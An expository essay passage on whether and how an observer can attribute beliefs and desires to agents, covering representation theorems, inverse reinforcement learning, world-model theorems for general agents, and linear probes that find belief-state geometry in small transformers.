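The test includes randomness so that only one policy is optimal. If the system could be certain that it had already succeeded, or if some observation could never occur, its behaviour in those situations wouldn't affect its chance of success, and several policies would be equally good. The paper shows that any environment with a unique optimal policy must avoid both problems for as long as the agent follows that policy.

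A policy that chooses at random can't be the only optimal policy. It is a mixture of other policies, and its probability of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them is at least as likely to succeed. But it can be one of several optimal policies. In the doom environment, for example, every policy is optimal because none can succeed.

A car-park barrier rises whenever somebody inserts a ticket. By the theorem, this is the only optimal behaviour for an agent that believes success will become impossible unless it rises at exactly those moments. The behaviour of every other deterministic system is also optimal for some beliefs and desires, so an observer cannot tell from this optimality alone whether a system is an agent.

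An earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues distinguishes agents from devices by their behaviour, but it starts with a defined class of each. That comparison can still be useful, but the theorem means that the answer depends on which goals and beliefs the class of agents includes, and somebody has to choose them before looking at any behaviour.

McGregor and his co-authors doubt that it is very useful to explain a real agent through a belief like the barrier's, and they concede that their framework cannot rank one attribution above another. Dennett's intentional stance is meant to help people predict behaviour. The barrier's supposed belief can't do that, because nobody can state it without first writing down everything the barrier does.

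### Updating as if success had not yet happened

An attribution should also make sense after the agent's next observation. Suppose a policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, and the agent acts and observes something. McGregor and colleagues show that the observer should then update the environment on that action and observation, and also on the supposition that no success has occurred, even though the agent can't see the success signal and may well have succeeded. They call this value-laden filtering. With an ordinary Bayesian update on the action and observation alone, the rest of the agent's behaviour is sometimes not optimal for the updated environment.

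They illustrate it with two environments, X and Y. We can suppose that with probability 0.9 the agent succeeds at the first step and enters X, where only action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it fails and enters Y, where only action B brings success. The agent can't tell X from Y. If it takes B, it is certain to succeed at least once, because it has either succeeded already or will do so now. If it takes A, its probability of succeeding at least once is only 0.9. So it should take B, even though it is nine times as likely to be in X as in Y.

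Suppose an observer arrives after the first step and thinks the agent wants at least one success from then on. An agent with that goal and a probability of 0.9 for X would take A. To explain why this agent takes B, the observer has to attribute a different belief to it. Value-laden filtering gives one such belief, that the agent is certainly in Y. Unlike the belief state of earlier sections, this belief depends on what the agent wants.

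The observer can restore ordinary updating by changing the attributed environment so that no further success signals follow the first. This leaves every policy's probability of at least one success as it was. The observer can now say that the agent gives X a probability of 0.9 and takes B because there is nothing left to gain in X. A POMDP would treat the case in the same way, by including past success in the hidden state and rewarding only the first success. So the same action fits an agent that is sure it is in Y and an agent that thinks it is probably in X. (Either kind of updating can fail if the agent's memory is limited, as with the absent-minded driver, a standard puzzle in decision theory.)

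### What preferences can reveal

Decision theorists have more encouraging results, called representation theorems, but these start from much richer information. Von Neumann's procedure measures utilities when the agent knows the probabilities. Frank Ramsey had already shown in 1926 how to obtain both utilities and credences (degrees of belief) from preferences.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains his method. Ramsey first looks for a proposition *N* that the agent doesn't care about, such as that the number of stars is even. Suppose the agent prefers reward *a* to reward *b*, but is indifferent between "*a* if *N*, *b* if not" and "*b* if *N*, *a* if not". Then its credence in *N* must be ½, and gambles on *N* can take the place of von Neumann's lotteries in measuring utilities. To find its credence in some other proposition *X*, Ramsey looks for a sure reward *a* that the agent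 values exactly as much as a gamble that pays *b* if *X* is true and *c* if it is false. Then

Cr(*X*) = [ *U*(*a*) − *U*(*c*) ] / [ *U*(*b*) − *U*(*c*) ]

For example, if an agent is indifferent between a sure reward with utility 7 and a gamble that has utility 10 if the tiger is on the left and 0 if it isn't, the agent's credence that the tiger is on the left is 0.7.

The best-known theorem of this kind is Leonard Savage's, from 1954. In Savage's theorem, an act assigns an outcome to every state of the world, and the agent can compare any two acts. If the agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, it ranks acts by expected utility under exactly one probability function and, apart from the choice of unit and zero, exactly one utility function.

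This uniqueness depends on a further assumption, that an outcome is worth the same in every state. We can see why from the tiger problem with a penalty of 20. Suppose we raise the starting probability of "tiger left" from 0.5 to 0.8, and multiply every reward the agent receives when the tiger is on the left by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. We also lower the probability of "tiger right" to 0.2 and multiply the rewards there by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Opening the right-hand door at once was worth

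0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5

and is now worth

0.8 × 6.25 − 0.2 × 50 = −5

The same cancellation happens for every other policy, however long the agent listens, because the tiger doesn't move. So even an observer who knew how the agent ranked all possible policies couldn't tell whether it began with a probability of 0.5 or 0.8. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that the standard theorems can't correctly represent agents whose utilities depend on the state, and that people are arguably such agents.

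Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem, uses preferences among propositions. The agent might prefer that it be sunny tomorrow rather than cloudy, although it can bring about neither. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. In this theory an observer can trade probability against desirability even without changing what any preference is about:

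| Tomorrow's weather | Probability, first account | Desirability, first account | Probability, second account | Desirability, second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Cloudy | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rainy | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

On the first account, the agent thinks sun and rain are equally likely and likes sun as much as it dislikes rain. On the second, it thinks sun is three times as likely as rain, but dislikes rain three times as much as it likes sun. Both accounts imply the same preferences among all propositions about the weather. For instance, "sunny or rainy" has a desirability of 0 on both accounts, the same as "cloudy", so the agent is indifferent between the two.

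In general, if having no news has desirability 0, we can replace each probability *P* with *P*(1 + *cV*) and the corresponding desirability *V* with *V*/(1 + *cV*) without changing any preferences, for any constant *c* that keeps 1 + *cV* positive. In the table, *c* is ½. The probabilities are unique only when desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because then *c* must be 0.

| Result | What the observer has to know | What this determines |
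|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences among lotteries with known probabilities | Utilities, apart from unit and zero |
| Savage | Preferences among all acts | Probabilities, and utilities apart from unit and zero, if outcomes are worth the same in every state |
| Jeffrey and Bolker | Preferences among propositions | A family of probability-desirability pairs, with unique probabilities only if desirability is unlimited in both directions |
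| McGregor and colleagues | All inputs and outputs | A set of goal-belief pairs that may have little in common |

Preferences are also harder to observe than behaviour. An optimal policy shows which action the agent ranks first after each history, but not how it ranks the others. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that we can misread an agent's preference between two options even when we see it choose between them. Someone who takes an apple instead of a banana may do so only because they think the banana is made of wax. Offering a choice can also change what the agent believes. If someone offered you a gamble between peace in Syria and the ability to play the piano, you would have to revise your view of what that person could do. Real agents also never face most of the choices that the theorems need.

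### Being representable as having beliefs

Even a unique representation might not describe what is going on inside the agent. Meacham and Weisberg give the analogy of a cash machine, which we can represent as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one.

Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who begins as an ideal maximiser of expected utility. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. A representation theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, because it depends only on his preferences.

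Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorem doesn't rule this case out. To call it impossible, we would have to assume that a state with no influence on what Holmes prefers can't be a desire, which is a further claim about how minds work. They also doubt this assumption on empirical grounds. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would still leave the room sooner than brush one off a desk. Fear interferes between their beliefs and their actions, so we would infer the wrong beliefs from their actions alone.

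Dennett could accept the mathematics and deny that there is any further fact about what Holmes believes, so the objection is less damaging to him than to a realist like Fodor. But Meacham and Weisberg think that even people who regard beliefs as useful fictions should choose those fictions on the basis of psychological research.

Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that the same preferences can also be represented in other ways. We could, for example, replace each probability *p* with *b* = 9*p* + 1, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. An agent that assigns 0.97 to "tiger left" and 0.03 to "tiger right" would then have degrees of belief of 9.73 and 1.27, which add up to 11. If we say that it weights each utility by (*b* − 1)/9 instead of by *b*, our description implies the same choices as before. So the theorem doesn't show that the agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, unless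 we have already decided that it maximises expected utility in the usual sense.

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that nothing in these theorems connects the constructed probabilities with a person's actual degrees of belief. He would rather start with James Joyce's argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability because this brings them closer to the truth. That argument doesn't involve action, so he has to connect degrees of belief with preference afterwards.

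The separation argument has the same gap. An agent that only counts reports can behave exactly like one that computes a posterior, so an observer can't tell from behaviour alone which of the two they are watching.

### Inferring rewards

In AI, inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that explains an agent's behaviour. Researchers usually assume that they know the environment, so they only have to infer the agent's rewards, not its beliefs as well. Even then, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, and doubling all the rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

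The tiger agent may not even want the prize. If we subtract 20 from the reward for opening either door, the prize is worth −10 and the tiger −40. With a hearing accuracy of 0.85, opening at a lead of two is still optimal, because the agent must eventually open a door to end the episode, and the subtraction lowers the value of every policy that does so by the same amount. The agent now dislikes what is behind both doors and opens one only because listening forever would be worse.

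All of this assumes that the agent chooses well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that if we allow it to choose badly, its behaviour is compatible with almost any rewards. If we reversed the sign of every reward and assumed that the agent always picks the worst policy by its own standards, we would predict the same behaviour. In principle, a program that only labels photographs of cats could want a flourishing human life and be very bad at pursuing one.

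### Predictions instead of hidden states

The observer also chooses the hidden states. Every account so far has given the tiger agent beliefs about a tiger, but in 2001 Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh showed how to replace hidden states with predictions about future observations, in what they called a predictive state representation.

In a predictive state representation, a test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "listen, and hear 'left'". The prediction for a test is the probability of its observations if the agent takes its actions. The representation summarises the history by the predictions for a few chosen tests, which are enough to calculate the prediction for any other test. For a POMDP with a finite number of hidden states, there is always a representation with no more tests than hidden states.

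In the tiger problem with hearing of 0.85, a single prediction is enough until the agent opens a door. Let *m* be the probability that the next report will be "left". At the start it is ½. After a report of "left", the new value is

*m*′ = 1 − 0.1275/*m*

and after a report of "right" it is

*m*′ = 0.1275/(1 − *m*)

where 0.1275 is 0.85 × 0.15. Two reports of "left" take *m* from 0.5 to 0.745 and then to 0.829, and a "right" after the first "left" brings it back to 0.5. An agent that opens the right-hand door when *m* reaches 0.829, and the left-hand door when *m* falls to 0.171, follows exactly the policy in the table at the start of this section.

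The agent still has an estimating part and a choosing part, and the rewards affect only the choosing part. But the estimate is now about what the agent will hear, and the formulas for updating it contain no variable for the tiger. We can convert *m* into a probability for the tiger, since *m* = 0.15 + 0.7*p*, so the two descriptions contain the same information. In this version, though, the interface between Rosas's two modules consists of expectations about experience.

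### Simplicity and knowledge of the environment

A natural way to choose among the belief-desire pairs that fit the car-park barrier is to prefer the simplest. An environment built to test for one particular policy has to contain a copy of that policy, whereas a short description of a goal and a few facts about the world can generate complicated behaviour. This is a good reason to explain a chess player's moves by the desire to win.

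However, simplicity helps less than it seems to. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any complete account of an agent's behaviour must be detailed enough to reproduce its policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. The empty account "it wants to do exactly this" is only a few words longer than that description, so the sensible account can't be much shorter than the empty one. Simplicity also gives no reason to prefer a penalty of 10 to a penalty of 20.

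The observer may know more than the agent's behaviour. If someone has measured the agent's hearing at 0.85 and can assume that the agent knows this figure, that rules out the third row of the first table, and the belief state at a lead of two must be 0.970. The penalty could still be anything from 4.1 to 52.8. The assumption may also be false, since real agents may be wrong about their own hearing.

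In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) allow for such mistakes. They assume that an animal acts rationally according to its own model of the world, which may be false, and try to infer that model and the animal's rewards together. Their test case is a virtual-reality task from neuroscience, in which the animal steers towards a place where a "firefly" briefly flashed and earns a reward if it stops close enough. The animal can tell from the ground how fast it is moving, but there are no landmarks, so it has to keep track of its own position. The experimenter can see where the animal goes but not the noisy signals it relies on.

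The researchers trained neural networks to act well for a family of models and rewards, then searched for the model and reward that made an agent's movements most probable. With 500 simulated trials, their estimates came close to the true values.

This is good evidence that belief-like and desire-like quantities can be recovered together under favourable conditions. The simulated agent was rational by its own standards, and its true model belonged to the family that the researchers searched. Kwon and colleagues tested simulated agents because nobody knows the true values of these quantities for an animal.

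### Looking inside

An observer who can inspect the agent's internals has more evidence. Finding a component that changes with each report but not with the penalty would support one account over another, which behaviour alone can't do. It would also distinguish Holmes before the blow from Holmes after it.

Inner states still need interpreting. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* interprets them with a map from the system's physical states to probability distributions, which must change by Bayes' rule. Suppose we find a counter inside a tiger agent that holds the lead. We could map a count of two to a probability of 0.970, assuming the agent's hearing is right 85 per cent of the time, or to 0.845, assuming it is right 70 per cent of the time. Under both maps, the probabilities update correctly with every report and, with a penalty of 20, the agent's actions are optimal. We can tell from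 the mechanism that the agent summarises its evidence in a single number, but not which probability that number stands for.

### Watching the agent in many tasks

Changing the task can distinguish belief-desire pairs that can't be told apart from the counter alone. If the observer raises the penalty for meeting the tiger from 20 to 100 and makes sure the agent knows, an agent that assumes an accuracy of 0.85 will wait for a lead of three, while one that assumes 0.7 will wait for a lead of four. A different change separates the first two rows of the table, where the penalties are 20 and 10. If the observer adds a fine of 35 for meeting the tiger, the totals become 55 and 45. The first agent will then wait for a lead of three, while the second will still open at a lead of two.

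Two theoretical results extend this idea to agents that do well in a wide range of tasks. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent whose average performance is close to the best possible must have a world model and a belief-like memory. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) shows that an agent that is optimal for enough different goals must implicitly encode a predictive model of its observations. A model of observations is weaker than a model of hidden states, as the formulas for *m* illustrate.

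The theorem about deterministic systems still applies when we observe the agent on more tasks. We can treat any series of tasks as one long task, and the agent's behaviour across all of them as one policy. If that policy is deterministic, some artificial goal and belief will make it uniquely optimal. The experiment with the penalties rules out such accounts only because the observer assumes that the agent wants to avoid the fine, and that its belief about its own hearing stays the same when the fine changes. The second assumption is that beliefs don't depend on rewards, which is part of what the separation argument was meant to derive.

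## Whether a capable agent has to contain beliefs

If every agent that chose well had to contain beliefs, an observer would have less to assume. The separation principle shows only that a designer can build an optimal policy from a belief state and a rule for acting on it. Nayebi points out that the classical results leave open whether an optimal agent must compute a belief state.

### Tables and counters

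Three agents could handle the simplified tiger problem in different ways. The first computes the posterior after every report. The second looks up its history in a table and takes the action listed there. With a large enough table, it can get arbitrarily close to optimal. The third keeps only a running count of how many more reports favor one side than the other, and opens a door when one side is three ahead. Its designer may have used probabilities to choose three, but the agent needs only a memory with seven possible values, from three ahead on the left to three ahead on the right.

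For the original game, where the required lead is two, Cassandra and colleagues draw a machine of the third kind, which they call a policy graph. It has five nodes, each labelled with an action, and the agent's latest report determines which node comes next. An agent that follows the graph acts optimally without a state estimator. Kaelbling and colleagues add that such a graph uses the least memory needed to act optimally, though nobody knows how to predict a graph's size from the size of the problem. For example, when hearing accuracy is 0.65, the tiger problem stays the same size, but the required lead is five and the graph needs eleven nodes.

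So an optimal agent doesn't have to compute a posterior. Rosas makes the weaker claim that any agent approaching optimality must compute something as informative as the posterior. The table and the counter are consistent with this, because anyone who knows how well the agent hears can convert a history or a count into the posterior.

### Different posteriors, same actions

The weaker claim fails in another problem from the same paper by Cassandra and colleagues. An agent is somewhere on a four-by-four grid, with the goal in the bottom right corner. All the other cells look alike. The optimal policy is to alternate between moving down and moving right until the goal appears, and the agent only has to remember which move comes next.

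We can check this for a simple version, in which moves always work unless a wall is in the way and the agent is equally likely to start in any of the fifteen cells other than the goal. After *d* moves down and *r* moves right, neither more than three, the agent has reached the goal from (*d* + 1)(*r* + 1) − 1 of the fifteen starting cells. Alternating between down and right keeps this number as high as possible after every move: 1, 3, 5, 8, 11 and 15.

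Meanwhile, the posterior changes a lot. At the start, each of the fifteen cells has probability 1/15. After four moves without success, the agent must be in one of the three cells that touch the goal, with probability 3/7 for each of the two beside it and 1/7 for the diagonal one. In both cases the agent is about to move down and its memory is in the same state, so nobody could tell from its memory which posterior is correct.

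The belief state is sufficient for choosing the best action, but it can contain more information than the choice requires. An optimal agent can treat two histories as the same whenever the same plan is best after both. In the extreme case where the reward never varies, every policy is optimal, including one that repeats the same action forever and remembers nothing.

### Unique policies and simple networks

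Rosas anticipates such worries, noting that almost every finite POMDP has only one optimal solution because an arbitrarily small change to the rewards can break a tie.

This rules out the constant reward as an exact case, but if the changes that break the ties are worth only a millionth of a point per step, an agent that ignores them loses almost nothing. A nearly optimal agent can therefore still do without the posterior. A unique policy can also have many implementations. In the tiger problem with a penalty of 100, no two actions tie at any lead, yet the counter and the posterior both produce the optimal policy. In the grid, a tiny bonus for moving down would make down-first alternation the only optimal route to the goal, but the agent would still have to remember only which move came next.

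Rosas also cites evidence that deep learning favours simple implementations, which is a good reason to doubt that a trained network is a gigantic table. But a counter is simpler than Bayes' rule, and taking turns is simpler than tracking fifteen probabilities. Simplicity favours the posterior only where no such shortcut exists, though such cases may well be common in complicated environments. Measurements inside trained networks can show what training tends to produce, but they can't show that an optimal policy has to work that way.

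### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to have proved that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection. It explains that, under strong assumptions, the theorem shows that to keep its environment as predictable as possible, a regulator must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby count this policy as a model, even though it might assign the same action to every state.

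Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that holds for every good regulator. They count an agent as a regulator if the combined system of agent and environment can stay forever within a set of acceptable conditions. An observer can interpret each internal state of such an agent as a belief about which states the environment might be in.

Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heating off when the temperature reaches 24 °C and on again when it falls to 20 °C. The temperature is therefore between 20 and 23 while the heating is on, and between 21 and 24 while it is off. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat believes the temperature is in the first range when it is heating and in the second when it isn't. These beliefs also change as they should. If the room is at 20 to 23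 degrees with the heating on, it must be at 21 to 24 a minute later, and if the thermostat hasn't switched the heating off by then, it can't be at 24.

The theorem applies to a doorstop too. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its supposed belief about the door never changes, however complicated the door's movements are. Virgo and colleagues accept this result and say that such a trivial interpretation need not be taken seriously. They also stress that the observer chooses which goal to attribute to the system and how to interpret its states. Their theorem therefore allows an observer to attribute beliefs to an agent, but it doesn't establish whether the agent keeps track of anything.

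### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues get a stronger conclusion by requiring more of the agent. It has to achieve many different goals in an environment whose state it can see. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen eventually and then switching on the dishwasher in the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent is deterministic and may be imperfect, but for every goal up to a certain depth, its probability of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the highest possible.

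To see how such an agent reveals what it knows, imagine a robot that picks up a cup with probability *p* at each attempt. We want to find *p* without watching a single attempt, so we offer the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press a red button, then make 100 attempts, of which at most *k* succeed;
- press a green button, then make 100 attempts, of which more than *k* succeed.

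The robot's first action commits it to one of these, and an optimal robot picks the likelier one. We repeat the question with different values of *k*. If *p* is 0.3, the probability of at most 29 successes is 0.462 and of at most 30 is 0.549, so the robot presses the green button for every *k* up to 29 and the red one from 30 onwards. From the switch at 30 out of 100, we estimate that *p* is 0.3.

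An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but not very far off. With *N* attempts, the error of the estimate *p̂* satisfies

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[ *p*(1 − *p*) / (*N*(1 − *δ*)) ]

Richens and colleagues state the bound in terms of depth, which is 2*N* + 1. For *p* = 0.3, *N* = 100 and *δ* = 0.1, the depth is 201 and the error is at most √(0.21/90), or about 0.048. In fact, the robot has to switch at exactly 30 in this case, because pressing the wrong button at *k* = 29 or *k* = 30 would reduce its chance of success by more than a tenth, and at other values of *k* by even more.

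A poor agent reveals just as much if its goals are long enough. With *δ* = 0.9, the robot needs to achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but 900 attempts still give the same bound of 0.048. The bound is less informative for rare events. If the cup explodes once in a thousand attempts, the bound for 100 attempts and *δ* = 0.1 is 0.0033, more than three times the probability of an explosion, so the robot might know nothing of the danger. Agents that pursue only one-step goals don't need a model either, because they only have to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

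Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the error shrank roughly as the theorem suggests.

The theorem yields a world model, the transition probabilities *T*. These include what we ordinarily call beliefs about means, such as how likely an attempt is to succeed, and the belief state doesn't include those. But the theorem doesn't yield a belief state, because an agent that sees the state has no need to estimate it. The agent also "contains" the model only in the weak sense that someone can calculate it from the agent's policy, which would be equally true of an enormous table that paired every goal and history with an action. Richens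 and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan.

One variant comes closer to ordinary belief. If we assume that the agent does well according to its own model, though not necessarily in the real world, we can use the same questions to recover that model, including its mistakes. But this variant assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

### Random policies and hidden states

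*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the theorem also holds for agents that choose at random, as long as *δ* is less than ½. This condition excludes a robot that tosses a coin to decide which button to press. Such a robot succeeds half the time whatever *p* is, so its choices reveal nothing about *p*. The bound is looser for random agents, and with *p* = 0.3, 100 attempts and *δ* = 0.1, it is 0.074 instead of 0.048.

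Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. Exactly 30 successes in 100 attempts can come in a huge number of orders, and the original proof treats each order as a separate way of achieving the goal. Cifuentes compares only two sequences at a time, such as one success and three failures in a row. If *p* is 0.3, three failures have a probability of 0.343, so an optimal agent prefers them to one success. Four failures have a probability of 0.240, so it prefers the success. These two choices show that *p* is between 0.276 and 0.318.

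The extension to hidden states is more surprising. Suppose the robot can't see where it is or whether it has picked up the cup. Once it has pressed a button, it can act at random. There is no time limit, so it will eventually make its 100 attempts, and the number of successes will have the same distribution as before. Acting at random from then on is therefore optimal for these goals. The robot has to know *p* to press the right button, but it never has to know where it is or whether it has achieved its goal.

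This proof therefore yields a world model but doesn't support the belief state, because the optimal policy in the proof ignores every observation. In another of Cifuentes's examples, two states look the same, and the agent needs a different action in each to reach a third. An agent that always responds to the same observation with the same action never reaches the third state, but one that acts at random is certain to reach it eventually, even without memory.

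The result also assumes that goals are described in terms of the true hidden states. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. In the tiger problem, each report has such a penalty.

### Bets that force an agent to remember

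Nayebi's theorems bear most directly on memory. They apply to agents that can't see the state and may choose actions at random. Such an agent only has to do well on average over a set of tasks, whereas Richens and Cifuentes require a minimum performance on every goal.

The tasks are bets. An evaluator picks a history and a test, which consists of a sequence of actions and some event that the agent might observe as it carries them out. The agent bets for or against the event and succeeds if it is right. Its regret is 1 − *V*/*V*\*, where *V* is its probability of success and *V*\* is the highest probability it could have achieved. If the chance of the event differs from ½ by *m*, and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability *w*, its regret is

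*w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*)

For example, suppose the evaluator asks the agent on the grid to bet for or against seeing the goal during its next two moves, down and then right. Before it has moved, the chance is 3/15, or 0.2, so it should bet against. After four unsuccessful moves, the goal is certain to appear, so it should bet for. If it remembers only that its next move is down, it can't tell the two situations apart. Always betting for gives it a regret of 0.75 in the first situation and 0 in the second, and the average of 0.375 is the lowest it can achieve.

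Nayebi proves a general bound of this kind. Suppose that with probability *q* the evaluation picks two histories that the agent's memory merges, along with a test whose chance is at least ½ + *γ* after one history and at most ½ − *γ* after the other. Since the agent has to bet the same way after both, its probabilities of being wrong add up to 1, and its average regret is at least

*q* × *c*(*γ*)/2, where *c*(*γ*) = 4*γ* / (1 + 2*γ*)

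On the grid, *γ* is 0.3 and *q* is 1, so the bound is 0.75/2, exactly the 0.375 that the agent can achieve. The bound also implies that an agent whose average regret is 0.03 can merge histories that differ this much in at most 8 per cent of cases. An agent that does well on such bets therefore has to remember, in some form, whatever separates the histories.

These bets don't force the agent to remember probabilities. Someone who is 60 per cent sure of an event and someone who is 90 per cent sure will both bet on it. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the correct predictions differ, yet the best bet is the same for every test. To recover the probability the agent assigns to an event, the evaluator has to offer a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, much as von Neumann and Ramsey did. With *K* evenly spaced lotteries, the average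 squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4*K*²). If the agent has no regret and there are ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

Even then, the evaluator recovers predictions about observations. An agent could store these as a posterior over hidden states, but the theorem is equally compatible with formulas that predict the next report without mentioning a tiger. From the weaker, even-odds bets, the evaluator recovers only some distinctions between histories. Nayebi shows that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets, and neither remembers anything it doesn't need for them, their memories make the same distinctions. Nayebi notes that which distinctions are necessary depends on the task. They can be much coarser than the posterior, which is the opposite of what Rosas's claim requires.

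According to one corollary, if the situation sometimes changes in a way that reverses the best bet, a good agent must keep track of which situation it is in. Nayebi compares the variables that do this to emotions, which affect many kinds of behaviour at once. By the direction-of-fit test, however, these variables are more like beliefs than desires, because they record a fact about the agent's circumstances and new evidence ought to correct them.

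### Goals from outside

In all three papers, the researcher supplies the goals. The agent's policy takes a goal and the history as inputs, and the researcher changes the goal to see how the action changes. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning, which produces a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a world model and a policy. Their own method recovers the world model from a policy and a goal. So the theorems can't explain where desires come from. They also don't derive the separation of goals from knowledge, because the policy already takes the goal as a separate input.

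Whether an agent needs beliefs also depends largely on its range of goals. Rosas's argument concerns an agent with a single reward that never changes, and for such an agent a counter or a habit of taking turns may be enough. An agent needs a world model when it has to pursue many long goals, and it needs detailed memory when its tasks depend on details of its history. To show that beliefs are required, the separation argument would therefore also have to assume that the agents are general. That assumption is plausible for people, but it is separate from the assumption that they are optimal.

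## Belief-like states found in trained networks and animals

An agent can act optimally without a belief state, so researchers have to look inside a particular network or animal to find out whether it has one. They have done this most thoroughly with artificial neural networks, where they can record every number inside the network and train it on data from a process they know completely.

### How to look for a posterior

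After each history *h*, a network contains a long list of numbers, its activations *a*(*h*). If the researcher designed the process that produced the history, Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior *b*(*h*). The researcher then looks for a fixed matrix *W* and vector *c* such that, for every history,

*b*(*h*) ≈ *W* *a*(*h*) + *c*

A fitted map of this kind is called a linear probe. Researchers fit it on some histories and test it on others, and usually report *R*², the share of the variation in the posterior that the probe recovers. An *R*² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average posterior.

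A good fit shows that the activations contain information about the posterior. To test whether the network uses this information, the researcher changes the activations to match a different posterior and checks whether the output changes as Bayes' rule predicts.

### Transformers that predict sequences

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) began this line of work with *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes at random and emits symbols, like a POMDP without actions or rewards. A transformer's residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

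They explain why a network that only predicts the next symbol would need a posterior, using a process that endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. Someone who starts watching in the middle and sees "0, 1" can work out that the random digit comes next. Someone who sees "1, 0" can't tell whether a 0 or a 1 is due. In both cases the next digit is 0 with probability ½. But if it is 0, the first observer should then expect another 0 and the second a 1, so a network that treated the two histories alike would soon make mistakes.

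Their main experiment used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. A posterior over three states is a point in a triangle, and the posteriors for all possible histories form an intricate fractal. A linear probe found nearly the same fractal in the network's 64-dimensional activations. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the probe on only 20 per cent of the data. When they paired each history with the posterior of some other history, the probe put every point in the middle of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals by itself.

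A second process emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the points recovered from the network matched distances between posteriors closely (*R*² = 0.95) but matched distances between next-digit predictions poorly (0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next digit. In this case, the posterior was spread over several layers, and no single layer contained all of it.

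Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network carries out Bayesian updates. They also mention a hand-built transformer for the second process that predicts perfectly, although no linear probe can recover the posterior from it. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require the posterior to be linearly decodable, so the discovery that trained networks represent it this way is a discovery about training.

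In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how a transformer computes the posterior. Bayes' rule updates the posterior one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer's attention combines information from all earlier positions at once. In a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3, they found that attention adds up a separate contribution from each past symbol, with less weight on older ones.

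We can compare this sum with the posterior in one of their settings, where the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.7 and emits its own symbol with probability 0.6. After a single A, the sum and the posterior both give the A state a probability of 0.6. After a long run of As, the posterior levels off at 0.818, but the sum reaches 0.926, because each A adds to the sum as if the others hadn't already made the A state likely. The activations just after attention form a fractal that fits the sum. The next part of the network reshapes it into the fractal of true posteriors, so the network ends up with a good posterior without following the steps of Bayes' rule.

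In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied how transformers represent a world with several independent parts. They merged the outputs of five processes into a single symbol, so that nothing in the data showed that there were five. One posterior over all the combinations would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate ones need only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained transformer used about 11, and larger models with room for all 242 also tended to learn the compact form. When the researchers replaced some symbols with random ones, so that tracking the parts separately would lose information, networks still began with about ten dimensions and added more only later in training.

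Rosas co-wrote this paper, and it gives some support to his idea that training favours modular solutions. But the modules here are all estimates. The network separated its information about different parts of the world, which is not the same as separating beliefs from desires.

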